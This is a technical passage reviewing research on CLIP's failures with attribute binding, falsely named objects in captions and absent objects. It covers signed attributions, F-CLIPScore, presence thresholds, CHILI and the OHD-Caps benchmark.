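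In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh argue for the second explanation. They tested CLIP's image and text vectors separately, using rendered scenes with two objects. For each type of object, such as a cube, they trained one linear classifier, called a probe, to predict its colour or other attribute from the image vector, and another to predict it from the text vector. The table compares the probes' accuracy with CLIP's accuracy in choosing between a true caption and one with the attributes swapped, where guessing gives 50%.

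| Scenes | Caption choice, CLIP | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | Caption choice, LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

The probes' official chance level of 12% for eight attributes is again too low, because a probe could guess right about half the time from a vector that recorded both colours in a scene but not which object had which. Koishigarina and colleagues provide a better baseline by training encoders to recognise attributes without associating them with objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's vectors clearly do better, but their margin over this baseline is much smaller than their margin over 12%, especially for text.

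LABCLIP gives more direct evidence that the information can be used. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and trained a linear transformation of the text vector on true and swapped captions. This transformation can't add information that the image vector lacks, so the accuracies of 94% to 97% show that the image vector distinguishes most of these scenes. LABCLIP helps less with photographs, where it raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on a test with swapped attributes. NegCLIP, which retrains the encoders, reached only 71%, so the frozen encoders may not be the main obstacle there.

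For two simple objects, then, most of the loss occurs when CLIP compares the vectors. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues from geometry that, under certain conditions, images with different bindings must get identical vectors. CLIP evidently doesn't meet those conditions in these scenes, because a probe can tell the bindings apart, which would be impossible if the vectors were identical. The probe's success also weakens the shared-neuron account. Judging by its parameter count, the model in these experiments was the size of ViT-L/14, the version in which Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found shared neurons, so such neurons don't prevent the binding from reaching the image vector.

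### What crowding removes

The image encoder does lose some information when there are more objects. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many, while the text probes stayed above 80%. Accuracy held up better on the simpler task of detecting whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained a red sphere. A classifier trained on the image vectors did this with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own caption scores were at chance.

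Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the loss in Vision Transformers more generally. They list every possible object, such as "red square" or "blue circle", and record which ones are present in a scene as a string O of ones and zeros. The binding information in a representation Z is how much Z reduces the uncertainty about this string:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

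H(O) is the uncertainty about O before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which they estimate from the errors of trained probes. A weak probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so the method can underestimate the information but, apart from sampling error, shouldn't overestimate it.

By this measure, the class token contained less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects, while the full set of patch tokens contained nearly all of it. CLIP's image vector comes from the class token alone. If CLIP follows the general pattern, much of the binding information is lost before the image is compared with the text, and a correction like LABCLIP could recover only part of it. The probe accuracy of 96% is consistent with this, because naming the colour of one object out of two is much easier than specifying everything in a crowded scene.

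### Two encoders with different rules

Why, then, does the cosine fail to reflect binding that both vectors contain? A follow-up paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. If each object's vector were just the sum of its colour and shape, swapping the colours would not change the total. For example, let red, yellow, cube and sphere have the values 1, 2, 3 and 5. A red cube with a yellow sphere gives (1 + 3) + (2 + 5) = 11, and a yellow cube with a red sphere gives (2 + 3) + (1 + 5) = 11.

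CLIP's object vectors contain a little more than this sum. In the animal scenes, a model that used only the separate properties explained 71% of the variation in the image vectors, and one that used whole objects explained 84%. For text vectors, the figures were 84% and 92%. Information about which properties belong together is therefore a small part of each vector. A probe can learn to use only that part, but the cosine depends on the whole vector and mostly reflects the shared properties.

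The small part also seems to follow different rules in the two encoders. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its properties, then tested them on scenes made entirely of new combinations. Probes could usually recover the individual properties from the predicted vectors, with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the combinations. They could rarely recover the objects, and for image vectors their accuracy never exceeded 20%. CLIP's vector for a red cube apparently can't be worked out from its vectors for other red things and other cubes. If each encoder has learned its combinations more or less separately from one another, there is little reason to expect the two encoders to match, particularly on combinations that are rare in training.

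This could also reconcile the earlier results. Koishigarina and colleagues tested their probes on held-out combinations, which must have been new pairings of familiar objects, because a probe trained without red cubes could hardly learn to output "red" for cubes. Lewis and colleagues tested colours and shapes that had never occurred together in training, and Uselis and colleagues find that CLIP's rule fails to generalise to such combinations.

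A model that compares the outputs of two encoders by cosine can still learn binding. Uselis and colleagues trained small models of this kind from scratch on synthetic scenes. The models identified unseen combinations almost perfectly once training covered enough of the others. About half was enough with 400 possible objects, and around 30% with 2,500 or more. The successful models combined properties partly by multiplying them. In the example above, multiplying within each object gives 1×3 + 2×5 = 13 for the true scene and 2×3 + 1×5 = 11 for the swapped one, so the two scenes no longer get the same value. Most of these models received lists of symbols instead of pictures, but encoders trained on pixels gave similar results.

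CLIP's training captions may explain why it didn't learn such a rule. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, blame captions that mention few attributes, leave out objects or describe only what the writer found most salient. They found that neither larger batches nor hard negative captions produced reliable binding, but that CLIP learned it almost perfectly from data without these defects. LABCLIP did succeed with swapped captions, but its best results come from rendered scenes whose captions give every object and its attribute. Captions of ordinary photographs leave much of this out. Someone describing a lemon beside an eggplant would seldom mention that the lemon is yellow, so CLIP rarely has to learn which of the two colours is the lemon's.

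## One object swapped in a caption: evidence against a match

A false word can count against a match, but most heat maps can't show this because they set negative values to zero. Signed attribution measures contributions and keeps the negative values. Two groups of researchers have used it on captions that are correct except for one object, such as one that names a cow when the photograph shows a horse. The false noun usually lowers both the matching score and the contribution of the real object's region. If the caption is already known to contain an error, negative values can also identify the false word fairly well. It is much harder to use them to tell whether a caption contains an error at all.

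### Where the negative evidence goes

Suppose a photograph shows brown horses on grass, and we could measure how much each word of "white horse" adds to the score through each region. The values below are invented, and we assume that "white" contributes the same amount on its own as in the phrase.

| Region | "horse" | "white" | Whole phrase | Phrase map after ReLU | "White" map after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
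| Horses | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The phrase map highlights the horses because the total, including the −0.02, is already positive before the ReLU is applied. The ReLU removes the −0.02 only in the map for "white" alone, which leaves that map blank.

Recovering the −0.02 therefore takes two changes: keeping negative values and separating the words of a phrase.

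### Attributing the score to pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) make both changes in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*. Their method gives a signed value to each pair of text token and image patch, and works for any differentiable model that compares the outputs of two encoders. They published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

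Pairs are the natural unit because the score multiplies the two vectors. Suppose the image vector were the sum of contributions p₁ and p₂ from two patches, and the text vector the sum of w₁ and w₂ from two words. The score would be

(p₁ + p₂)·(w₁ + w₂) = p₁·w₁ + p₁·w₂ + p₂·w₁ + p₂·w₂

and each term would belong to one patch and one word. A first-order method such as Grad-ECLIP gives the first patch a single value that combines p₁·w₁ with p₁·w₂. A second-order method keeps the four terms apart.

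Real encoders don't simply add up their inputs, so Moeller and colleagues measure how each encoder's output vector changes when the real input replaces an uninformative reference. The references are a black image I₀ and a text T₀ made of padding tokens, which are meaningless filler. Let g(I) be the image vector and h(T) the text vector, so that S(I, T) = g(I)·h(T).

1. Combine four scores: D = S(I, T) − S(I₀, T) − S(I, T₀) + S(I₀, T₀). This equals (g(I) − g(I₀))·(h(T) − h(T₀)), as one can check by multiplying out.
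2. Record the activations x of one layer of the image encoder for the photograph, and x₀ for the black image. Go from x₀ to x in N equal steps along a straight line. At each step, compute the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in every entry of the image vector for a small change in every activation. The average of these matrices is the integrated Jacobian J_I, and g(I) − g(I₀) ≈ J_I(x − x₀). The approximation improves as N grows, and Moeller and colleagues normally use 50 steps.
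3. Do the same for the text encoder, with activations y and y₀, to get J_T.
4. Substitute both results into D. This gives D ≈ Σ_ij A_ij, where A_ij = (x − x₀)_i (J_Iᵀ J_T)_ij (y − y₀)_j.
5. Add up all the values A_ij that belong to the same patch and the same token.

A pair gets a positive value when the patch and the word shift their vectors in similar directions, and a negative value when the directions are opposed. Adding up the values for the tokens of "horse" gives a signed map for that word within its caption. Adding up the map's values inside a box then gives one number for the word and the object.

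Moeller and colleagues then assume that the three scores involving a reference are close to zero, which would make D roughly equal to the matching score. This looks doubtful for CLIP, because even the swapped pairs in Cui and Fan's example had cosines of about 0.14 and 0.16. If the real pair scored 0.30 and the three reference scores were 0.18, 0.17 and 0.20, D would be 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.15, half the matching score.

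For a false word, explaining D may be more useful than explaining the whole score. The subtraction removes the score that the photograph and the caption would each get when paired with an uninformative reference, much as subtracting the map for an empty prompt does. But a value close to zero could change sign with a different reference, such as a grey image instead of a black one.

The values locate objects well. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the patch with the highest value for an object's name was inside the object's box 79.0% of the time on COCO and 72.1% on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. A simpler version of the method, with a single gradient step and zeros as references, reached 54.6% and 51.4%. Removing the patches with the highest values also lowered the score faster than removing patches at random.

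In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) likewise object that ordinary maps miss the interactions between image and text. In experiments on COCO and ImageNet, they found that second-order methods, including their own, outperformed first-order ones.

### Swapping one noun

Moeller and colleagues tested what happens when a caption is false by replacing one object in a correct caption with a different but plausible one. They did this by hand for the captions of 100 COCO photographs. They also generated pairs automatically with the procedure behind HNC, a dataset of hard negative captions that follow a simple template of subject, predicate and object.

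For each pair of captions, they compared the two matching scores. They also compared the attribution between the changed word and the image region showing the object named in the true caption.

| Share of pairs in which the false caption gives a lower value | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Attribution to the true object's region | 95.2% | 74.1% |

(Exactly 100 pairs would give whole percentages, so the number evaluated on COCO must have been slightly different.)

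Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP is clearly sensitive to a swapped noun. The result is nearly the same on SugarCrepe, a larger benchmark. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored the true caption higher than one with a replaced object in 94.1% of SugarCrepe cases.

A lower attribution for the false noun doesn't necessarily mean that the region counts against it. If the horse's region gets +0.05 from "horse" and +0.02 from "cow", the region still supports a match with "cow", but less than it supports one with "horse".

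The two rows are also not independent. The attributions add up to D, so a drop in the score will usually appear somewhere among them, and the most obvious place is the pairing of the changed word with the true object's region.

In at least 15% of the HNC pairs (89.1% minus 74.1%), the score fell but the attribution to the object's region did not, so a map of the changed word would have shown no loss of support there. The drop in score must have come from other regions, from other words whose representations changed with the noun, or from the reference scores that the attributions leave out.

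### A word and the wrong object

In a second experiment, Moeller and colleagues examined the sign of the attributions. They selected COCO photographs with at least two kinds of object, each appearing only once. For a picture of a dog and a frisbee, they would compute the attribution between each word, "dog" and "frisbee", and each object's box.

A word's attribution to its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. Its attribution to the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, rising to 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models can lower the score for mismatches as well as raise it for matches.

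In this test, a negative value is strong evidence of a mismatch, but a positive value is weak evidence of a match. Negative values occur in 65.6% of mismatched pairs and at most 2.9% of matched ones, so they are roughly 23 times as common in mismatched pairs. Positive values are only about 2.8 times as common in matched pairs (97.1% against 34.4%).

It is less clear that the negative values are a response to the other object. If a word's attributions to irrelevant regions scatter around zero, about half of them will be negative, and 65.6% is only moderately higher. Comparing the values for "dog" on the frisbee and on a patch of lawn of the same size would settle this. Overlapping boxes could also lower the share of negative values. When a dog holds a frisbee in its mouth, the frisbee's box contains part of the dog, which may give "dog" a positive value there.

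Both words in this test also describe something in the photograph, and neither experiment fully shows what happens when a word in a false prompt has no region of its own. The swapped captions do name an absent object, but the only reported result for them is whether the attribution fell. Reporting the attribution's sign as well would show how often an absent object gets a negative value at the region of the object it replaced.

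### Objects that usually appear together

CLIP has most difficulty with objects that often share a scene. Moeller and colleagues collected about 200 COCO examples for each of three models in which less than 20% of a word's positive attribution fell inside the correct box. They sorted these failures by hand into five groups:

- scenes whose objects usually occur together, such as sports courts, bathrooms and offices;
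- highlights that spill over the edge of the box;
- objects that are partly hidden;
- objects that the model mistakes for something else;
- difficult or unusual scenes.

The correlated scenes made up about half of the failures in all three models. Positive attributions to the wrong object were also common in these scenes.

Moeller and colleagues suggest that contrastive training may not provide enough supervision to separate objects that commonly appear together. If nearly every training photograph of a tennis racket also shows a court, a model can match the caption by recognising the court. They propose adding training examples, possibly synthetic, that break up these combinations.

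This is a serious weakness for detecting false words, because plausible errors tend to name something that belongs in the scene. "Racket" is a likely mistake in a caption for an empty tennis court, and the court may well give the word a positive value. "Giraffe" would probably be easier to catch, but it is less likely to appear in the caption.

The 20% cutoff exaggerates the problem for small objects, though. If a box covers 5% of the image, a uniform map would put 5% of its attribution inside it. A model could put 15% there, three times as much, and still count as a failure.

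The same applies to differences between kinds of object. With a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs, on average 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". Sheep usually fill more of a box than a snowboard does, and their boxes may be larger too. But size can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on COCO improved most classes without changing the objects, raising the share of cases in which the highest value fell inside the box from 63.3% to 83.2%.

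The fine-tuning used the ordinary contrastive loss, without bounding boxes. In one of the paper's examples, a surfboard that was in the picture received a negative attribution before fine-tuning. A word can therefore get a negative attribution because the model has learned it poorly, even when the object is present.

### A false noun and a false modifier

These results are compatible with those for "white horse", which usually scored only a little below "horse", because Moeller and colleagues count how often the score falls, not how far. A tiny drop for every caption would count as 100%.

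The two studies also change different words. When "white" is added to "horse", the horse in the image is still the main evidence for the phrase, but replacing the noun removes that evidence. The SugarCrepe results that Nam and colleagues report fit this explanation. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 94.1% of cases when the false one replaced an object, 79.2% when it replaced an attribute and 65.2% when it replaced a relation.

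Signed attributions, which can be positive or negative, could show how a false modifier affects CLIP's score. The test would measure the attribution between "white" in the phrase "white horse" and the horses' region in photographs of brown horses. A value near zero would suggest that CLIP makes little use of the word there. A negative value for brown horses and a positive one for white horses would mean that the mismatch affects CLIP's score, even though the noun's contribution outweighs it. The near-identical maps for "horse" and "white horse" would then reflect a limitation of the maps.

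The test would need the same measurement for true modifiers, and for "white" paired with other regions, as a baseline. It would also have to account for the influence of earlier tokens on later ones in CLIP's text encoder. By the later layers, the token for "horse" may carry information about "white". Moeller and colleagues usually take their activations from the second-to-last layer, and they warn that such representations aren't strictly tied to the input at the same position. Evidence against "white" could therefore appear under "horse". Repeating the test with "a horse that is white" would help, because the colour then comes after the noun.

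Moeller and colleagues caution that their attributions are approximations and are not guaranteed to be robust or faithful to the model. They also cite recent proofs that attribution methods have fundamental limits, especially for inferring what would happen if a feature were different. An attribution of −0.02 for "white" therefore doesn't establish that removing the word would raise the score by 0.02. The only way to find out is to score the phrase again without it.

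### Finding the wrong word

Nam and colleagues use negative values to find the wrong word in a caption. Their method works only on the text side, so it gives each word one value for the whole image and doesn't show which region the value comes from.

In the text encoder, the end-of-text token collects information from the words through attention, as the class token does from the image patches. Nam and colleagues multiply each attention weight a in the last three layers by the gradient of the score, ∂S/∂a. They keep the negative products, which earlier methods set to zero. They then average the products over the attention heads and layers, and over the tokens of each word. A negative average means that more attention to the word would tend to lower the score. They count a word as wrong if its average is below a small negative threshold.

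On most benchmarks with a single error per caption, the method picks the word with the lowest value. FOIL consists of COCO captions, half of which have one noun replaced by a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "car". nocaps-FOIL is built the same way but covers a wider range of objects. HAT contains mistakes that captioning models actually made, which can involve several words. The table gives the percentage of false captions in which each method found a wrong word.

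| Method | FOIL | nocaps-FOIL | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attributions, ViT-B/32 | 73.2 | 60.3 | 19.3 |
| Negative attributions, ViT-H/14 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 34.8 |
| ALOHa | 40.0 | 45.2 | 20.3 |
| CHAIR | 79.0 | 14.4 | 6.7 |

The earlier tools ALOHa and CHAIR need extra information about each photograph, such as human-written captions. The negative attributions do well without it, at least on artificial errors. FOIL captions average about 11 words, so picking a word at random would succeed about 9% of the time. Picking a random noun would be a fairer baseline, since the false word is always a noun. In a caption with three nouns, a random pick would be right a third of the time.

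Nam and colleagues also tried removing each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal raised the score most. On nocaps-FOIL, this found the false word in 56.6% of cases, compared with 71.6% for the attributions. Nam and colleagues describe the removal method as superior, but their figures show the opposite. Removing a word makes the caption shorter and often ungrammatical, which can lower the score even if the word was false.

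Picking the word with the lowest value always flags something, even in a correct caption, just as stretching a heat map to its own maximum always highlights something. In a correct caption about a clock on a building, the method picked the full stop, and in another about "medium rare steak" with broccoli, it picked "medium". In the paper's opening example, it correctly picked "snowboard", but snowboards were also the objects that Moeller and colleagues' LAION-trained model located worst. It would be useful to know how often the method flags "snowboard" when the image does contain one.

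### Deciding whether any word is wrong

With a fixed threshold, the method can also leave a caption unmarked, which makes the task harder. Nam and colleagues tested this on Rich-HF, a set of 955 prompts with generated images, where people had marked the words that didn't match the image. With ViT-H/14 and the looser of two thresholds, the method found 51.6% of the wrong words, but only 36.5% of the words it flagged were wrong. With the stricter threshold, 48.7% of the flagged words were wrong, but the method found only 23.1% of all the wrong words. Judging by the dataset's averages, roughly 20% of all words are wrong, so the method does better than flagging words at random, but a single flagged word is not reliable evidence of an error.

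At what appears to be the stricter threshold, the method detected 33.7% of the wrong nouns, 20.5% of the verbs, 18.7% of the adjectives and 7.6% of the numbers. This again suggests that a false modifier produces a weaker signal than a false noun.

To judge a caption as a whole, Nam and colleagues combine the flagged words with the matching score:

F-CLIPScore = (1 − S) × (sum of the values of all flagged words)

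The result is 0 if no word falls below the threshold and negative otherwise. Average precision measures how well the result separates false captions from true ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of false captions for a random one. With ViT-H/14, F-CLIPScore raised average precision from 0.763 to 0.806 on FOIL and from 0.722 to 0.794 on nocaps-FOIL, where half of the captions are false. With ViT-B/32, F-CLIPScore made almost no difference.

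On HAT, ViT-H/14 reached only 0.360, which is barely better than a random ranking because about 34% of the captions there are false. The plain score of ViT-B/32 was slightly better, at 0.385. Many of the false alarms involved backgrounds or small objects, such as "sky", "stairs" and "television". The artificial errors in FOIL are evidently much easier to detect than the mistakes that captioning models make.

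In one SugarCrepe comparison, the false caption has an extra attribute, much like "white horse" against "horse". With ViT-L/14, the plain score was higher for the true caption in 71.5% of cases, and F-CLIPScore was higher for it in 84.3%. When the false caption had an extra object instead, the figures were 78.3% and 88.9%. But F-CLIPScore did slightly worse than the plain score when the false caption replaced or swapped words instead of adding them.

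Nam and colleagues suspect that the plain score favours longer captions whether or not they are correct. F-CLIPScore may have the opposite bias, because it adds up only negative values, so an extra word can lower the total but never raise it. Some of the improvement on added words could therefore come from a bias toward shorter captions. Adding true details to the captions would show how much, because a good measure shouldn't penalise those.

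F-CLIPScore can also fail when a caption hardly fits the image. Nam and colleagues found that when the matching score is extremely low, the gradient spreads over many words, so few of them fall below the threshold. The caption can then receive a good F-CLIPScore despite an obvious error. They suggest first setting aside captions with extremely low matching scores, which requires a cutoff for that score.

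## An object missing altogether: whether the score reveals absence

Changing one noun in a true caption to make it false usually lowers CLIP's score, but seeing the drop requires the true caption's score for comparison. Someone who enters "bicycle" to find out whether a photograph contains one doesn't have that second score. They get a single number, say 0.19, and have to decide whether it is low enough to conclude that the photograph has no bicycle.

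Names of absent objects tend to score lower than names of present ones. The difference is clear when the object is unrelated to the scene, but almost disappears when the scene suggests the object. CLIP scores "tail" about as high when a cat's tail is out of sight as when it is visible. The cut-off score between present and absent also varies with the wording, the version of CLIP and the data used to set it.

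### Choosing between two absent objects

Suppose a photograph shows neither a bicycle nor a car, and the two prompts score 0.19 and 0.17. With the usual scale of 100, as in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the softmax gives

p(bicycle) = e^19 / (e^19 + e^17) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

The 88% means only that "bicycle" fits better than "car". If we add the prompt "grass" and it scores 0.24, the probability of "bicycle" falls to 0.7%, although its score stays at 0.19.

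Some systems try to reject absent objects by discarding any prediction whose probability is too low. *A novel Framework for Open-Vocabulary Multi-Object Recognition using CLIP* (2026) describes one that applies a fixed threshold after the softmax. With two prompts, any threshold below 0.88 would accept the absent bicycle. The same rule can reject objects that are present. If a photograph contains a dog and a horse and both names score 0.26, each gets a probability of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 discards both.

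Competition of this kind may partly explain a result in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026). COCO photographs contain 2.9 kinds of object on average, but CLIP responded to only about one per photograph, usually the most prominent. A low probability can therefore mean that something else in the picture stands out more.

### Where to put the cut-off

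The alternative is to skip the softmax and compare the cosine with a fixed value. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024) does this to select images for testing automated driving systems. For four prompts, the best cut-offs corresponded to cosines between 0.221 and 0.260, so a photograph that scored 0.24 would pass for one prompt and fail for another.

The paper also estimates the cut-off automatically from the distribution of scores, but small errors in the cut-off can matter a lot. For one prompt, the estimate was 0.014 away from the best value, and the F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms, fell from 0.729 to 0.503.

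Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, fitted a general cut-off on 300,000 web images. They used OWL-ViT, a detector that looks for objects named in a text, to label objects as present or absent. They then fitted a curve that converts CLIP's score s into a probability of presence:

P(present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − c)))

Here a is the steepness of the curve, and c is the score at which presence and absence are equally likely. The value of c was 0.215 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.147 for a model of the same design trained on LAION data. The bicycle, which scored 0.19, would count as absent with the first cut-off and present with the second, so a value fitted for one version of CLIP can't be used for another.

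The cut-off also depends on how often the named object is present in the data. If the odds of presence are k times as high in use as in the fitting data, c should move to c − ln(k)/a. This may be one reason why a smaller, unbalanced sample of 20,000 images gave a cut-off of 0.234 instead of 0.215. The difference is about as large as the gap between "bicycle" and "car" in the example.

To measure how well the scores separate the two groups, Pokhrel and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen present case scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and CLIP reached about 0.90 on held-out images. The labels come from the detector OWL-ViT, so the figure measures agreement with that detector rather than with people.

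An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many false alarms. If the scores for present and absent objects follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies about 18% of each group. With that cut-off, checking all 80 COCO categories on a photograph that contains three of them would produce about 14 false alarms and two or three correct detections.

A low score is also weaker evidence of absence when the object is small. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) tested CLIP on pairs of sentences, one affirming and one denying that something exists. Among pictures that showed the object, the researchers removed those where it took up less than about a tenth of the image, which were 43% of the cases. CLIP chose the right sentence for 85% of the rest.

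Measuring the scores against reference words can make them more comparable. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) does this for 3D scenes, where a user may ask for only one thing. It corrects each word's general tendency to score high or low, then subtracts the highest reference word's score from the query's. A location counts as a match if the difference exceeds a threshold, which is the same for all queries but must be set for each dataset and set of features. Even *PROVE* (2026), which trains a model with a separate score for absence, needs a threshold chosen on validation images.

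### Tails that are out of sight

An object's absence is hardest to detect when the scene suggests the object. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases directly. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on a list of concepts, such as "tail", "paw" and "wheel", then predicts the picture's class from those scores alone. The scores are meant to explain the prediction, so a high score for "tail" should mean that the picture shows a tail. Many such models take the scores from CLIP to avoid the work of labelling the concepts.

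For each test, Kazmierczak and colleagues chose two classes and a concept that belongs to only one of them, such as tiger cats, gondolas and "tail". They compared CLIP's average score for the concept on three groups of images: cats with a visible tail, cats without one, and gondolas. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the concept scored higher on average. The images came from ImageNet, MonumAI (photographs of monuments) and CUB (photographs of birds). The scores below appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

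| Dataset | Right class, concept present | Right class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 ± 2.45 | 18.09 ± 2.38 | 16.71 ± 2.75 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 ± 1.74 | 15.61 ± 1.65 | 12.73 ± 2.06 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 ± 1.93 | 19.18 ± 1.37 | 14.82 ± 1.80 | 0.40 |

Removing the concept but keeping the class changed the average score by at most 0.17, whereas changing the class lowered it by 1.45 to 4.53. CLIP's score for "tail" evidently depends much more on whether the picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a tail.

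Suppose the ± values describe the spread of individual ImageNet scores and the scores follow bell curves. A cut-off of 17.1, halfway between the averages for cats with tails and for gondolas, would then accept roughly 88% of the cats with tails and 10% of the gondolas, but also 94% of the cats without a visible tail.

The general cut-off of 0.215 would cause the opposite error. Most of the visible tails and wheels would be classed as absent, because the groups with the concept average only 0.156 to 0.194. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, and a body part is harder to detect than a whole object.

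The failure may be less severe than it looks in this experiment. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the pictures without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A tail, for example, is often missing because the photograph is a close-up of the face, and the close-up could raise the score enough to hide a real drop caused by the missing tail.

The labels are also imperfect. CUB's concept locations come from an automatic detector, so a concept labeled "absent" may be one the detector missed. One CUB test treats "brown or grayish body" as absent from the rock wren, which is a greyish-brown bird. The paper lists only nine or ten combinations of classes and a concept per dataset. If each contributed a single comparison, a failure rate of 0.40 would be compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%.

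A cleaner test would score the same photograph before and after erasing the tail, which would keep the framing constant. The ImageNet result is good evidence that the class accounts for most of the score, but weaker evidence that the tail contributes nothing.

### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of the scene with a method called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). Like Grad-ECLIP, it splits the score into contributions from the layers, but it keeps every attention layer l instead of only the last, and divides each one's share among its heads h and the image's patches i:

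S = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

A(i, l, h) is the amount that patch i adds through head h of layer l, and ε is everything that doesn't pass through attention, mainly the MLPs. For each head, the values of A form a small heat map, which CHILI divides into three parts.

1. **Pseudo-registers.** Vision Transformers tend to use a few patches to store information about the whole picture, so a bright value there says little about location. CHILI smooths each map with a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Whatever the filter removes is the pseudo-register part.
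2. **Object.** On a set of images with outlined concepts, CHILI measures how well the bright half of each head's smoothed map overlaps with the true outline. Heads with a better overlap get a higher weight w, between 0 and 1. The object part of a map is w times the smoothed map.
3. **Context.** The rest of the smoothed map, 1 − w times its values, counts as context.

Adding up the object parts gives a new score that replaces the ordinary one. CLIP itself needs no retraining.

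The names "object" and "context" are misleading because CHILI divides a patch's value between them without regard to what the patch shows. If a head has a weight of 0.6 and a patch has a smoothed value of 0.10, CHILI assigns 0.06 to the object and 0.04 to the context whether the patch shows the cat's tail or the sofa. The weights also stay the same for every picture, so the object score doesn't drop to zero when the tail is missing. It still includes whatever comes from the heads that usually locate concepts well.

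The improvement in detection is correspondingly small. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing images that contain the concept from images of the same class that don't.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Pseudo-register part | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| LTC, an earlier method | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI, object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

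On ImageNet, CHILI ranks a picture with the concept above one without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On CUB, it is no better than LTC. These figures are far below the 0.90 that Pokhrel and colleagues measured. The tests differ in several ways, but the most important is probably that theirs didn't restrict the absent objects to ones the scene strongly suggests.

CHILI also improves the maps a little. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used them to outline ImageNet objects, the average overlap with the true outlines rose from 57.1% to 60.2%. For object parts, it rose from 46.2% to 47.7%. Neither result concerns absence, because the outlined objects and parts were present in the images.

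Replacing the ordinary score with the object score hardly changed how well the concept bottleneck models classified images. Accuracy fell from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. The ordinary models' high accuracy is no evidence that their concept scores are right, because a score for "tail" that responds to cats rather than tails is just as useful for predicting "cat".

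### True captions against 27 false ones

CLIP often misses false objects in longer texts too, even though these give it more to compare. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) built OHD-Caps, a benchmark with 500 images each from COCO, Flickr30k and nocaps. Each image has one correct caption and 27 altered ones.

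To make the altered captions, they used a segmentation model to list the objects in the picture, then chose nine absent objects: three at random, three that are common in the dataset and three that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Each group of three gives seven combinations of one, two or three objects, or 21 in total. GPT-4 inserted each combination into the correct caption. For the other six captions, it removed one or two real objects from the correct caption or, where the caption didn't mention them, changed something else, such as a colour.

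A model passes if the correct caption scores higher than all 27 others.

| Model | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 3.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 19.0% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 27.5% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 39.2% |
| BLIP2, matching module | 48.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 82.5% |

ViT-L/14 therefore scored at least one altered caption above the original for 81% of the images. The error rate per caption can be much lower, because a model passes a test only if it gets all 27 comparisons right. If the comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right 94% of the time would pass only 0.94^27 ≈ 19% of the tests.

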